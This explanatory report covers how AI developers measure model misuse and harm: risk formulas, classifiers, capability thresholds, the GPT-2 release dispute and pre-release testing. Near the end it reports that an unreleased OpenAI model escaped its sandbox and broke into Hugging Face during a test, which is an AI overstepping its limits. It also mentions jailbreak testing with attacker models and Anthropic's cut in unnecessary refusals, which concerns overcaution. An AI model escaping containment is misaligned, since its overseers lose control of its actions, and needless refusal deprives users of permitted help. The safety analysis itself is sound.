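# Measuring the misuse and harm of language models: what developers do and what they have learned

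## What developers measure, and OpenAI's first account of the difficulty

A language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a large body of text and then writes text in reply to requests. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft offer these models to the public as chat products. They also sell access through an API, which lets other firms' software send requests to the model. Most use is ordinary, such as writing code and letters, summarizing text, and helping with homework. But some people use the models to run scams or spread propaganda, and others are harmed by answers that nobody meant to be harmful. Developers try to measure how often this happens and how bad it is because they have to decide whether to release a model and what to guard against after its release.

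*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the aim of such work as understanding how severe and how likely a potential harm is. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the evidence for this is robust for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, but for some other risks it still comes from modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. Much of this unevenness comes from where the developer stands in relation to the harm.

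### From request to harm

Harm from a language model is the last of several steps. A person sends a request, the model returns an output, and somebody uses that output in a way that may harm someone. For example, a fraudster asks for a letter in the name of a bank. The model writes it, the fraudster mails it to ten thousand people, and a few of them send money.

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can see the request, the output and the account that sent the request, but not what the user does with the output. If the output is a scam letter, for example, the user sends it through another company's mail service, and the victim's loss appears, if anywhere, in bank or police records.

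Psychological harm is even harder to observe. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) point out that it may build up over many conversations and depends on the user's circumstances, neither of which a single exchange reveals. Studies that measure such harm follow people over time or ask them how they have changed, but telemetry, the usage records a product sends back to its maker, does not include that information. The team therefore chose to measure only the model's output. It built detectors for eight behaviors, including when the model claims to have emotions or presents itself as better than human company. It treated each detection as a risk factor, since an affectionate reply that is harmless once may be harmful when repeated many times.

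No company can have people read all its production traffic (the conversations real users have with a released model), so developers rely on classifiers, which automatically sort text into categories. A classifier's flag rate differs from the true rate of the behavior because it flags some innocent cases and misses some real ones. On a test set with human labels, the best detector that Akpinar and colleagues built had a precision of 0.86, meaning that 86% of its flags were right, and a recall of 0.76, meaning that it found 76% of the real cases. If both figures held in live use, the true rate would be the flag rate times 0.86 divided by 0.76. They may not, because the team had stocked the test set with positive cases, and false alarms make up more of the flags where a behavior is rarer. The team checked only flagged responses in outside collections of conversations, so it gave no estimate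 of how common the behaviors were.

A developer can also misjudge a request when it sees only its own part of an operation. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) describes accounts that planned with OpenAI's ChatGPT and carried out the plan elsewhere. A Russia-based actor used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for another firm's video model, and a group of Chinese-language accounts used it to refine phishing automation for the Chinese model DeepSeek. OpenAI wrote more generally in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that malicious activity seldom stays on one platform. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, anyone can run the model on a private computer, and the developer sees neither the requests nor the outputs.

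*Misuse* is a person's use of a model to cause harm or break the developer's usage policy. A *harmful output* is a response that can injure the user or others, whether or not anyone intended harm. A fraudster has attempted misuse even if the model refuses to help and produces no harmful output. Harmful outputs can also occur without misuse, as when a model tells a sick person the wrong dose of a medicine. *Prevalence* is the share of messages, conversations or users in which a behavior occurs, and *severity* is how bad the harm is if it happens.

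How a developer defines misuse affects what it counts. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* defines it as uses that violate "laws and democratic values". The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, objects that current laws are poorly suited to AI and that nobody has defined the values. He argues that someone who uses AI to assemble a new virus is dangerous whether or not the law forbids it. A usage policy is at least written down, but a developer can't count a use as a violation until it has written a rule against it.

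*Uplift* is how much more a person achieves with the model than with the other tools available. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) sets the comparison against open-source documents, search engines and ordinary software, and assumes a determined user. A related idea is "marginal risk", the risk that a model adds to what already exists. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) used it to build a framework for judging studies of misuse, and rated the marginal risk of open models low for one kind of misuse and considerable for another. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most current evaluations still do not systematically compare models with such baselines.

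### The product behind the estimates

Most numerical estimates of risk, however elaborate, come down to a multiplication along the chain:

*expected harm due to the model = N × p × q × s × c*

Here *N* is the number of uses of a particular kind in a given period, *p* the chance that a use produces a harmful output, *q* the chance that a harmful output leads to harm, *s* the severity of that harm, and *c* the share of the harm that would not have happened without the model. The table shows an example calculation of the product for fraudulent letters, using only invented figures.

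| Factor | Invented value | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| *N*, requests a month for letters in a company's name | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 requests |
| *p*, chance that the model writes a fraudulent one | 0.5% | 10,000 fraudulent letters |
| *q*, chance that such a letter finds a victim | 2% | 200 victims |
| *s*, average loss per victim | $1,500 | $300,000 |
| *c*, share that would not have happened without the model | 20% | $60,000 a month |

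The developer can count *N* in its logs and estimate *p* by having people or another model judge a sample of outputs. For the other factors, it relies on outside evidence or guesses. If *q* could be anywhere from 0.2% to 5%, and *c* from 5% to 50%, the answer ranges from $1,500 to $375,000 a month, even with the two well-measured factors held fixed.

This affects comparisons less than totals. If a new safeguard halves *p*, the estimate halves whatever the other values are, as long as the letters it stops were as dangerous as those it lets through. Often they weren't, because clumsy fraudsters are easier to refuse than skilled ones, and skilled ones take more money. Harmful outputs can therefore fall by more than harm does.

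Researchers who study cyberattacks and biological weapons use a close variant of this method. For each type of attack, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the harm per success. It does this once with AI and once without, then subtracts the second result from the first. The subtraction replaces *c*. In the invented example, the fraudsters would have taken $240,000 without the model, and subtracting that leaves the same $60,000. Subtracting also shows where the added harm comes from. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes volume uplift (more attacks), efficacy uplift (a better chance that each succeeds) and target uplift (larger or better-defended victims).

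Developers usually test whether a model has a dangerous ability and add safeguards if it passes a threshold. Murray, of the research organization SaferAI, and his colleagues objected that this procedure doesn't estimate the risk itself, so nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are enough. Murray and his colleagues modeled nine kinds of cyberattack and estimated that the AI systems of 2025 raised the total risk in seven of them.

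They also advised against using their exact figures for decisions, and their work with experts suggests why. When nine cybersecurity specialists estimated the effect of AI on one scenario, they disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, the attempts each makes and the damage done, than about probabilities of success. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed one, while a sum of money has no upper limit. But the number of attackers and the damage are also quantities that a developer cannot measure from its own server data.

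Even the amount of harm that occurs without AI is uncertain. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate of $500 billion a year in cybercrime damage worldwide, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of that estimate. The two figures cover different things, since the larger one is global and includes spending on defense, but an analyst still has to choose a baseline somewhere between them. The team found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any figure. It also multiplies each estimate by a factor for how the model is released. The factor is 1 for a public API, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher than 1 for open weights, because users can copy the model and remove its safeguards. The team chose these values by judgment.

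### What OpenAI reported in March 2022

OpenAI ran into most of these difficulties before it had a formula for them. In June 2020 it opened an API to GPT-3, then its largest language model, and so had to monitor how paying customers used it. Nearly two years later, the policy researcher Miles Brundage and seven OpenAI colleagues described the experience in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022).

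OpenAI had tried to learn at small scale before it widened access. It analyzed risks before release, partly through red teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful outputs. It began with private trials, reviewed what customers planned to build, limited how much text they could generate and how fast, and held reviews after incidents. Staff had prepared above all for influence operations, which are campaigns that use deception to sway public opinion, and for malware written with Codex, its model for computer code. The company had studied the malicious use of AI since 2018, and its rules and detection systems reflected that research.

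By March 2022, OpenAI had detected and stopped hundreds of actors who were trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than disinformation. It had not foreseen some of these purposes, and had foreseen others but not expected them to be so common. Its examples were spam for dubious medical products and roleplaying racist fantasies.

OpenAI gave no figure for either, nor for the number of users among whom it had found the hundreds. The number of offenders a company catches depends on how many there are, how hard it looks, and what it looks for. OpenAI had built its detection for political content and malware, so its surprise at finding so much else is fairly good evidence that its forecast had been incomplete. It is weak evidence that influence operations were rare, because a competent propagandist takes more care to avoid notice than someone selling dubious medical products.

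One of the eight authors, Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's product safety team, later described a case from that period in *Moral hazard*, DT Next's reprint of his October 2025 essay for The New York Times. In the spring of 2021 his team found that a prominent customer's text-based role-playing game, which ran on OpenAI's technology, was turning into sexual fantasy, including scenes with children and violent abductions. In one analysis, more than 30% of players' conversations were explicitly lewd. Either the player or the model could start the sexual content, so the same transcripts held both misuse and harmful outputs that nobody had asked for. OpenAI debated for months and then prohibited erotic uses. The 2022 post mentions erotic content only as a category for OpenAI's classifiers and as a type of output that correlates with misuse.

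OpenAI also expected people to use its models to write long misleading articles, as earlier influence operations had done by hand, so it limited the length of the text its models would produce. It then ran a pilot study of long-form generation with a small number of customers and reported that output restrictions had little effect on policy violations. The staff came to think that short posts, which amplify misleading content or draw people to it, might be the greater risk. OpenAI did not publish the pilot's size or the rates it found, so outsiders cannot tell how small an effect it could have detected.

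OpenAI used the academic benchmarks of the time, which were fixed sets of questions or prompts with a scoring rule, but found that they often failed to reflect the risks it met in practice. Some were too narrow, measuring only gender bias about occupations, for example, while others were too broad and grouped every kind of offense as "toxicity". Many did not account for who was using the model and for what. Some used multiple-choice questions, which do not test open-ended writing, and some used prompts unlike those real users write. The benchmarks also did not measure some things that mattered to OpenAI's staff, such as whether a model obeys a safety instruction in its prompt and whether it produces kinds of output that tend to accompany misuse. Researchers had seldom built these datasets to guide a commercial service, and they had no traffic from such a service to learn from.

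In response, OpenAI developed its own measures of toxicity and its own classifiers for erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm. It used the classifiers to remove material from the text on which it trained later models, and the measures to check the effect of the removal. OpenAI acknowledged that the categories are hard to define, that filtering can introduce biases of its own, and that the people who label toxic text for the classifiers need protection for their mental health.

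All of this concerned the models' outputs, and OpenAI had much less evidence about what followed from them. Its several internal studies of social impact often raised "more questions than answers". It had heard of large productivity gains in copywriting and summarizing, and of jobs both lost and created, but lacked a good understanding of the net effect. OpenAI nonetheless wrote that its approach had allowed it to measure and reduce various harms compared with a more hands-off approach. It published no measurements for this comparison, and its account of the actors it had stopped and the rules it had written doesn't show how much harm the approach prevented.

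They did admit that OpenAI had first regarded GPT-3 as an internal research object and had filtered toxic text from its training data less aggressively than it might have. They also admitted that the company had been slow to deal with some misuse for which it had no clear policy. To give the discussion a firmer factual basis, OpenAI was "actively exploring" ways to share statistics on safety incidents that same year. It did not commit to doing so, and in his 2025 essay Adler was still asking the company for regular public reports on mental health risks.

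### The dispute over GPT-2

OpenAI's 2022 account presented deployment as a way to learn by releasing a model carefully, watching what happens, and correcting problems. Three years later, Brundage accused OpenAI of misdescribing the release of GPT-2, an early instance of that method. He had left the company in October 2024 after more than six years, saying that it had increasingly restricted what he could publish (Fortune, 2024).

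GPT-2 was a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in its network. In *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019), OpenAI announced that it would withhold the full model and publish a much smaller one. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months. MIT Technology Review (2019) reported that some researchers considered this a sensible precaution and others a publicity stunt. In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, publishing successively larger versions while partners studied the largest ones. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had built equivalents of GPT-2.

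OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November. It reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats. It also gave an early and crude measurement of uplift. Partners at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, and the version half its size, which was already public, scored 6.72. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model. But partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda.

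In March 2025 OpenAI looked back on its handling of GPT-2 in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company wrote that it used to expect artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at all cognitive tasks, to arrive in a sudden jump. It explained that a developer who expects this can only practice for that moment, and so treats current systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as OpenAI did with GPT-2. It now expects continuous progress and prefers to learn from each system in use. The passage has existed in at least two versions, since thezvi quotes it with the harsher phrase "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power".

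*OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reported Brundage's reply on the social network X. Brundage praised most of the document but said the GPT-2 release was "100% consistent" with the company's present method. He said OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each, and that none of the caution rested on a belief in sudden jumps. He worried more about the burden of proof. He saw a standard taking shape that would treat concerns as alarmist and let a company keep shipping unless someone brought overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

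The documents from 2019 support Brundage on the motive. OpenAI gave spam, fakery and abuse as its reasons, and it wrote nothing in February about general intelligence arriving suddenly. He is right about the method only from May onward. In the February announcement, OpenAI released only the small model and promised a later discussion, without giving a schedule for larger releases. Brundage co-wrote both the announcement and the May update, so he was defending his own work as well as the record.

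It is harder to tell whether the caution was needed, and the absence of observed misuse is weaker evidence than it seems. Until November the public had only the smaller versions, so OpenAI could learn little about the full model from this. Anyone who misused the published versions did so on private machines, where OpenAI could not see it. But the fact that other groups had rebuilt GPT-2 weakens the case for withholding it, because a harm that others could have enabled anyway adds little to *c*. The engineer Chip Huyen argued in 2019 that staged release was not particularly useful for a model so easy to replicate, though it might set a useful precedent.

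Like Brundage, *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk from AI, argued that a company building something it thinks might be catastrophic has the burden of proving it safe. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan, more narrowly, that learning from deployment works best when releases are frequent and each differs little from the last, and that OpenAI's next systems might differ a great deal.

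Jack Clark, who worked on the GPT-2 decision and later co-founded Anthropic, argues that well-founded forecasts of AI risk do come true at some point, but that forecasters have a poor record of predicting when, at what scale and how severely (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). He considers this a big problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify present policy.

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview, and it had more evidence for the decision than OpenAI had in 2019. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports that the model produced 181 working exploits in a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, while its predecessor had produced two in several hundred attempts. Anthropic had therefore measured the ability before general release, but it still had to estimate how many attackers would have used it and how much damage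 they would have done.

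## Deciding which harms to measure and how serious they are

Anthropic could count the exploits that Claude Mythos Preview wrote because it had already decided to test for hacking. Before measuring anything, every developer lists the harms it will look for and decides how serious a harm must be to justify delaying a release or restricting a model. If a harm isn't on the list, nobody builds a test or a classifier for it, and it stays out of the figures however often it occurs.

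### Lists of harms

Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* (2025) sorts harms into five dimensions: physical, psychological, economic, societal, and individual autonomy (people's freedom to make their own decisions). One misuse can fall under several of them. In a romance scam, for example, a fraudster pretends online to be in love with someone and then asks for money. The victim loses savings, may become depressed, and has made decisions based on a lie.

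Within each dimension, Anthropic's staff consider likelihood, scale, affected populations, duration, causality, technology contribution and mitigation feasibility. Likelihood covers much of *p* and *q* in the product *N × p × q × s × c*, and technology contribution is close to *c*. The product has no separate term for who the victims are, although a loss of $1,500 hurts a pensioner more than a company. Anthropic does not multiply its factors, and its *Building safeguards for Claude* calls the framework a "structured lens" rather than a formal grading system. Without weights for the factors, two reviewers can agree on all the facts and still rank two harms differently.

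Refusing harmless requests is also a problem. Anthropic adjusted Claude 3.7 Sonnet to give safe, helpful answers to ambiguous prompts instead of declining them, and reported 45% fewer unnecessary refusals. Which refusals count as unnecessary depends on what the company considers harmful.

An older scheme, proposed in 2023 by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind, divides evaluations into three layers called capability, human interaction and systemic impact. For a chatbot that gives medical advice, a capability test would count wrong doses in its answers. A human interaction study would test whether patients believe and follow the answers, and a systemic impact study might look at whether people stop going to doctors. A developer can run the capability test on its own computers, but it needs volunteers for the human interaction study and health records for the systemic impact study.

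OpenAI also keeps a general risk register. According to OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the company rates each risk by its likelihood and its impact on users, the public and OpenAI itself, then classes it as acceptable, in need of mitigation, or unacceptable. The register includes reputational risk, so a behavior can rank high partly because it would embarrass the company. OpenAI says that some risks are hard to quantify and that it relies on expert judgment for them.

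### Where companies set the bar

For the worst harms, the companies have separate documents with stricter rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
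- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm would reach the bar above.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome on that scale, or at that cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to stop it.

Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement met all five criteria. OpenAI set two capability thresholds in each area, High and Critical. A model with High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with Critical capability could create an unprecedented route to severe harm, and needs safeguards even during development.

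The second criterion excludes some very serious harms. In 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear and radiological weapons and made them a subject for further research. It cited the physical barriers to building a nuclear weapon, such as access to fissile material, and said that outsiders cannot fully study the subject without classified information. The choice of tracked categories therefore depends partly on what a private company can test.

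Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, without setting a number of deaths or dollars. Its examples are existential threats and the fundamental destabilization of global systems. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, and the policy's web page, last updated on December 2, still listed it as current (Anthropic, 2026). The table compares some of the policy's thresholds with OpenAI's.

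| Area | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | High: the model gives people with basic training meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021 | The model significantly helps people with, for example, a science degree to make and use weapons that could be catastrophic |
| New biological or chemical weapons | Critical: the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does the whole work without people | The model replaces scarce experts, so that a well-funded team no longer has to recruit a world-leading specialist |
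| AI research | Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months | The model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation |

Anthropic's speed test in the last row would be met much earlier than OpenAI's. Anthropic explains that if AI systems normally improve by a factor of 9 in a year, doubling the speed means two years' improvement in one, or a factor of 9² = 81. By the same arithmetic, OpenAI's test of five times the normal speed would mean a factor of 9⁵, or about 59,000. The companies use different baselines and OpenAI counts model generations, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable.

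Governments set lower thresholds for catastrophic harm. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. An attack that killed 200 people would meet that threshold but not OpenAI's. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore maintain separate documents to cover their legal duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently, and Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes a separate compliance framework for SB 53.

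A threshold is also hard to apply when a model comes close to it. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold then in force for automated AI research. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like. In its current policy, Anthropic gives little advance detail about which tests will decide this, and says developers should instead make a strong argument that their systems are safe. It concedes that companies may differ widely on what a good argument is.

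OpenAI faced a harder case that summer with its model Astra. The 2025 framework required the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August OpenAI paused work on Astra because the model might be Critical in cybersecurity, and announced that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on September 1, the first at that level. The threshold did have consequences, but when a company revises its rules just as a model reaches a threshold, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is correcting the rules or loosening them.

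### Testing whether a misuse is likely

Developers can use a capability threshold to judge what a model could do for a malicious user, but not whether such users will want it. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024), written by researchers then at Georgetown University and OpenAI, divides the investigation of misuse into three stages. Researchers first establish plausibility (can the model be used for a given harmful purpose at all?), then performance (how well does it work?), and then observed use (do people do it?). Romance scams, which are not among the paper's examples, show how different the three answers can be.

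To test plausibility, a red team would play the fraudster and ask the model to invent a suitor, keep up an affectionate correspondence for several weeks and lead it toward a request for money. One success is enough to establish plausibility, but a failure is weaker evidence against it, because a better prompt or some extra training might have succeeded. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem, and suggest a safety margin that treats near misses as plausible. Romance scams are almost certainly plausible, since a model that can write love letters can write them for a fraudster. The same holds for nearly any fraud that depends on writing, so a developer with limited staff couldn't use plausibility alone to decide which harms to measure first.

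How much a model helps a fraudster depends on what the fraudster could use instead, such as stock scripts, translation software or hired writers. In a hypothetical case, a hired writer costs $600 a month and keeps up 30 conversations, or $20 per conversation. With a model drafting the replies, the same writer keeps up 120, and the cost per conversation falls to $6, including $1 for the model. This would make the model attractive to fraudsters, but it might not produce four times as many victims, because the main limit may be how many people reply to them.

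Researchers cannot ethically test whether romance scam messages work by letting a fraudster target lonely people. They could instead ask volunteers to chat with a mix of strangers and models and rate how much they trust each one. They can test less intimate deceptions on real targets. Goldstein and Sastry cite a study in which Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent 7,132 US state legislators letters, some written by people and some by AI. The legislators answered the AI letters only a few percent less often than the human ones. But replying to a constituent takes much less trust than transferring savings, so the study is only weak evidence about romance scams.

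Goldstein and Sastry recommend examining the application, actor and frequency of observed use. Investigators might discover that fraudsters write the love letters themselves and use the model to translate them or to advertise for staff. A safeguard that stops the model from writing seductive messages would then miss most of the misuse. The actor might be one man with a laptop or an organization with hundreds of workers, and the misuse might involve ten accounts or ten thousand. The evidence can come from the developer's own monitoring, from journalists and other outside investigators, or from databases of incidents.

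All of these sources miss cases. A love letter written by a scammer reads like any other love letter, and Goldstein and Sastry point out that a single output is often impossible to judge without knowing where it went. Undetected scams may also differ systematically from detected ones. If only clumsy fraudsters get caught, collecting more cases will give a more precise picture of them but not of fraudsters in general.

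In terms of the product, plausibility shows only that *p* is above zero. Performance bears on *q* and *c*, and observed use on *N*.

### Violations, harms and marginal risk

A developer can most easily count violations of its own rules, but this count is a poor measure of harm because it includes harmless uses and misses dangerous ones. In April 2025, OpenAI did not allow people to use ChatGPT for political campaigning. A town council candidate who used it to write an honest leaflet about bus routes would have broken the rule without hurting anyone. A use can also be dangerous before a rule prohibits it. Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* announced that the policy would be extended to cover new or improved ways of breaking widely used cryptography. If a user had found such a method the week before, it would have been just as dangerous. Rule changes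 can also raise or lower a company's violation rate even if its users' behavior stays the same.

Absolute risk is the total harm done using a model, and marginal risk is the part that would not have occurred without it. The two can rank harms differently. Suppose that scam letters written with a model cost victims $1,000,000 a month, but 95% of this would have happened anyway. The marginal harm is $50,000. A rarer fraud, in which the model uses stolen messages to imitate a relative's style, costs victims $100,000 a month, but 80% of that depends on the model, so the marginal harm is $80,000. A developer that ranks by marginal harm will therefore work on the imitations first, even though the letters do ten times as much absolute harm.

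Studies that don't compare a chatbot with existing tools can alarm people unnecessarily. Goldstein and Sastry describe a 2023 exercise in which MIT students got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them. The exercise drew attention from policymakers and the press, but it did not test whether the chatbot was more useful than a search engine. Later studies that made a comparison gave a less clear picture of the danger.

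The result also depends on the baseline. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, before chatbots were in wide use. A baseline of everything available today would include rivals' models. If four companies had equally capable models, each could then truthfully report that withdrawing its own would prevent almost nothing, because users would switch to the other three, even if the four together had made a great deal of harm possible. A fixed early baseline avoids this problem, but it is less useful for estimating what one company's decision will change.

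A separate clause in OpenAI's framework lets it lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. If every company followed this rule, they could not keep lowering their safeguards below one another's indefinitely, but the least careful developer would still determine how far the others could lower theirs.

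Anthropic changed its whole policy on similar grounds. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organization GovAI, reports that early versions of the policy defined the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level and committed the company to pausing if it could not put them in place in time. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development and the world might be less safe. It says this situation has not yet arisen.

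The argument is reasonable for determined attackers, who will go wherever they can get help. It is weaker for harmful outputs that nobody sought. A patient who gets a wrong dose from one company's chatbot wasn't looking for a wrong dose, and the answer is no safer because a competitor is careless.

### Rare catastrophes and common losses

OpenAI says it sets a high threshold for severe harm so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. The best reason for this is that a company can learn from small harms and correct them, as OpenAI did with spam on GPT-3, but it would get no second chance after an engineered pandemic. Market pressure also does less to prevent disasters, because customers complain about bad answers every day but not about a disaster that hasn't happened.

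The case for focusing on common harms is that they are happening now and can be measured. Suppose that a million people a year each lose $500 through a model, a total of $500 million. A disaster that would cost $500 billion and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year has the same expected annual cost. A large survey could check the first figure, but the second rests on a guess. The chance of the disaster might as easily be one in a hundred or one in ten thousand, which would make its expected cost $5 billion or $50 million. This uncertainty is no reason to ignore the disaster, since the higher figure may be the true one, but it does mean that a developer cannot decide how to divide its staff by expected cost alone.

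Persuasion falls between the two kinds of harm. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked it as a possible source of catastrophe, but the 2025 version dropped it because it did not fit the new criteria. OpenAI argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, described the change as OpenAI no longer seeing mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

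In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi accepts that society must respond to persuasive AI but denies that this relieves OpenAI of its own responsibility. He points to the old Critical threshold, which described a model able to talk almost anyone into acting on a belief. His objection is sound for such a model, because its effects could be both sudden and hard to reverse. OpenAI's criteria better justify excluding ordinary propaganda, which builds up slowly and which other people can answer. Five months after OpenAI's decision, Google DeepMind made the opposite one, adding harmful manipulation to the capabilities covered by its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

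Measuring another harm takes money as well as attention. After one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, OpenAI introduced monitoring that samples every token, the unit of text a model processes, and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Constantin reports that this adds about 20% to the computing needed, and that OpenAI now requires it for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its most capable models. No company could afford such monitoring for every harm in a long taxonomy.

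### When the list turns out to be wrong

The breach came from a danger OpenAI had already identified. Its 2025 framework tracked cybersecurity and even warned that a capable model might bypass the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. But OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. Searching for malicious users would not have helped, since the model broke in during a test. Goldstein and Sastry acknowledge that their own framework mainly concerns misuse by people.

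In other cases, people prepare for the wrong category of misuse. OpenAI prepared for influence operations and then found spammers selling dubious medical products. Goldstein and Sastry give an older example from the 1980s, when US government analysts feared that if the source code for encryption became public, the Soviets would use it to break into American networks. Instead, criminals used encryption to hide their activities, including the exchange of child sexual abuse material. Goldstein and Sastry suggest that such errors can come from mirroring, in which analysts assume that an adversary will do what they would do themselves.

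To discover this kind of mistake, a developer needs a random sample of conversations and reviewers who can label a harm "other". Reading only what its classifiers flag is not enough, because they flag only the categories it has prepared. Suppose reviewers read 20,000 conversations and judge 40 to be harmful, of which 25 fit no category on the list. The classifiers could work perfectly on the listed categories and still miss more than half of the harm that reviewers can recognize.

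## Testing a model's outputs before release

Before release, a model has no user conversations to sample at random, so the developer has to supply the requests itself. Its staff collect prompts, have the new model answer them, grade the answers, and compare the results with those of the previous model. They then publish some of the results in a system card, the report on a model's safety tests that accompanies its release.

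### From prompts to a score

To test for bank fraud, for example, staff might collect 1,000 requests for letters in a bank's name. They would run each request several times, because a model chooses its words partly at random and may refuse once and comply the next time. A grader, which can be a person or another model, then judges each answer against written criteria. OpenAI uses an automatic grader that checks whether an answer is unsafe under the company's policies and whether the model complied with harmless requests. From such judgments a developer can calculate two rates:

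*safe completion rate = answers that do not break the policy ÷ all answers*

*wrongful refusal rate = refusals of harmless requests ÷ all harmless requests*

It needs both, because a model that refused everything would have a perfect safe completion rate and be useless.

Graders' mistakes matter more as models improve. Suppose a model answers 2% of prompts unsafely, and the grader catches 90% of these answers but wrongly fails 3% of the safe ones. The reported unsafe rate will be 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.03, or 4.7%. If the next model halves the true rate to 1%, the reported rate falls only to 3.9%, because most of the reported failures are false alarms. Pass-or-fail grading also doesn't show how severe the failures are, and automatic severity scales are not yet a dependable substitute. *HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found only a moderate correlation, 0.41, between two such measures.

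Models' scores can be compared only within the same round of testing. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI advises readers generally not to compare the card's scores with those in earlier cards, because the company's policies, graders and datasets change over time. OpenAI therefore lists older models beside the new one, so readers can see whether Astra did better than its predecessor. They cannot combine scores from several cards to measure how much safer the models have become over two years.

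### Where the prompts come from

An expert who writes prompts by hand can test for a specific danger, including one that no user has asked about yet. The model's answers are also easier to grade, because the expert knows what a dangerous one would contain. But writing the prompts takes a long time, and they may not be phrased the way real users would phrase them, which was one of OpenAI's complaints about academic benchmarks in 2022.

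Synthetic prompts, which a model writes, are cheap to produce and can cover thousands of variations, but they reflect the patterns typical of the model that wrote them. OpenAI tests for jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's training to refuse, with sets written by attacker models such as its own GPT-Red. A new model trained against one attacker may have learned to resist only the kinds of jailbreaks that attacker writes. For Astra, OpenAI therefore took half the prompts in each set from an attacker it had not used in training.

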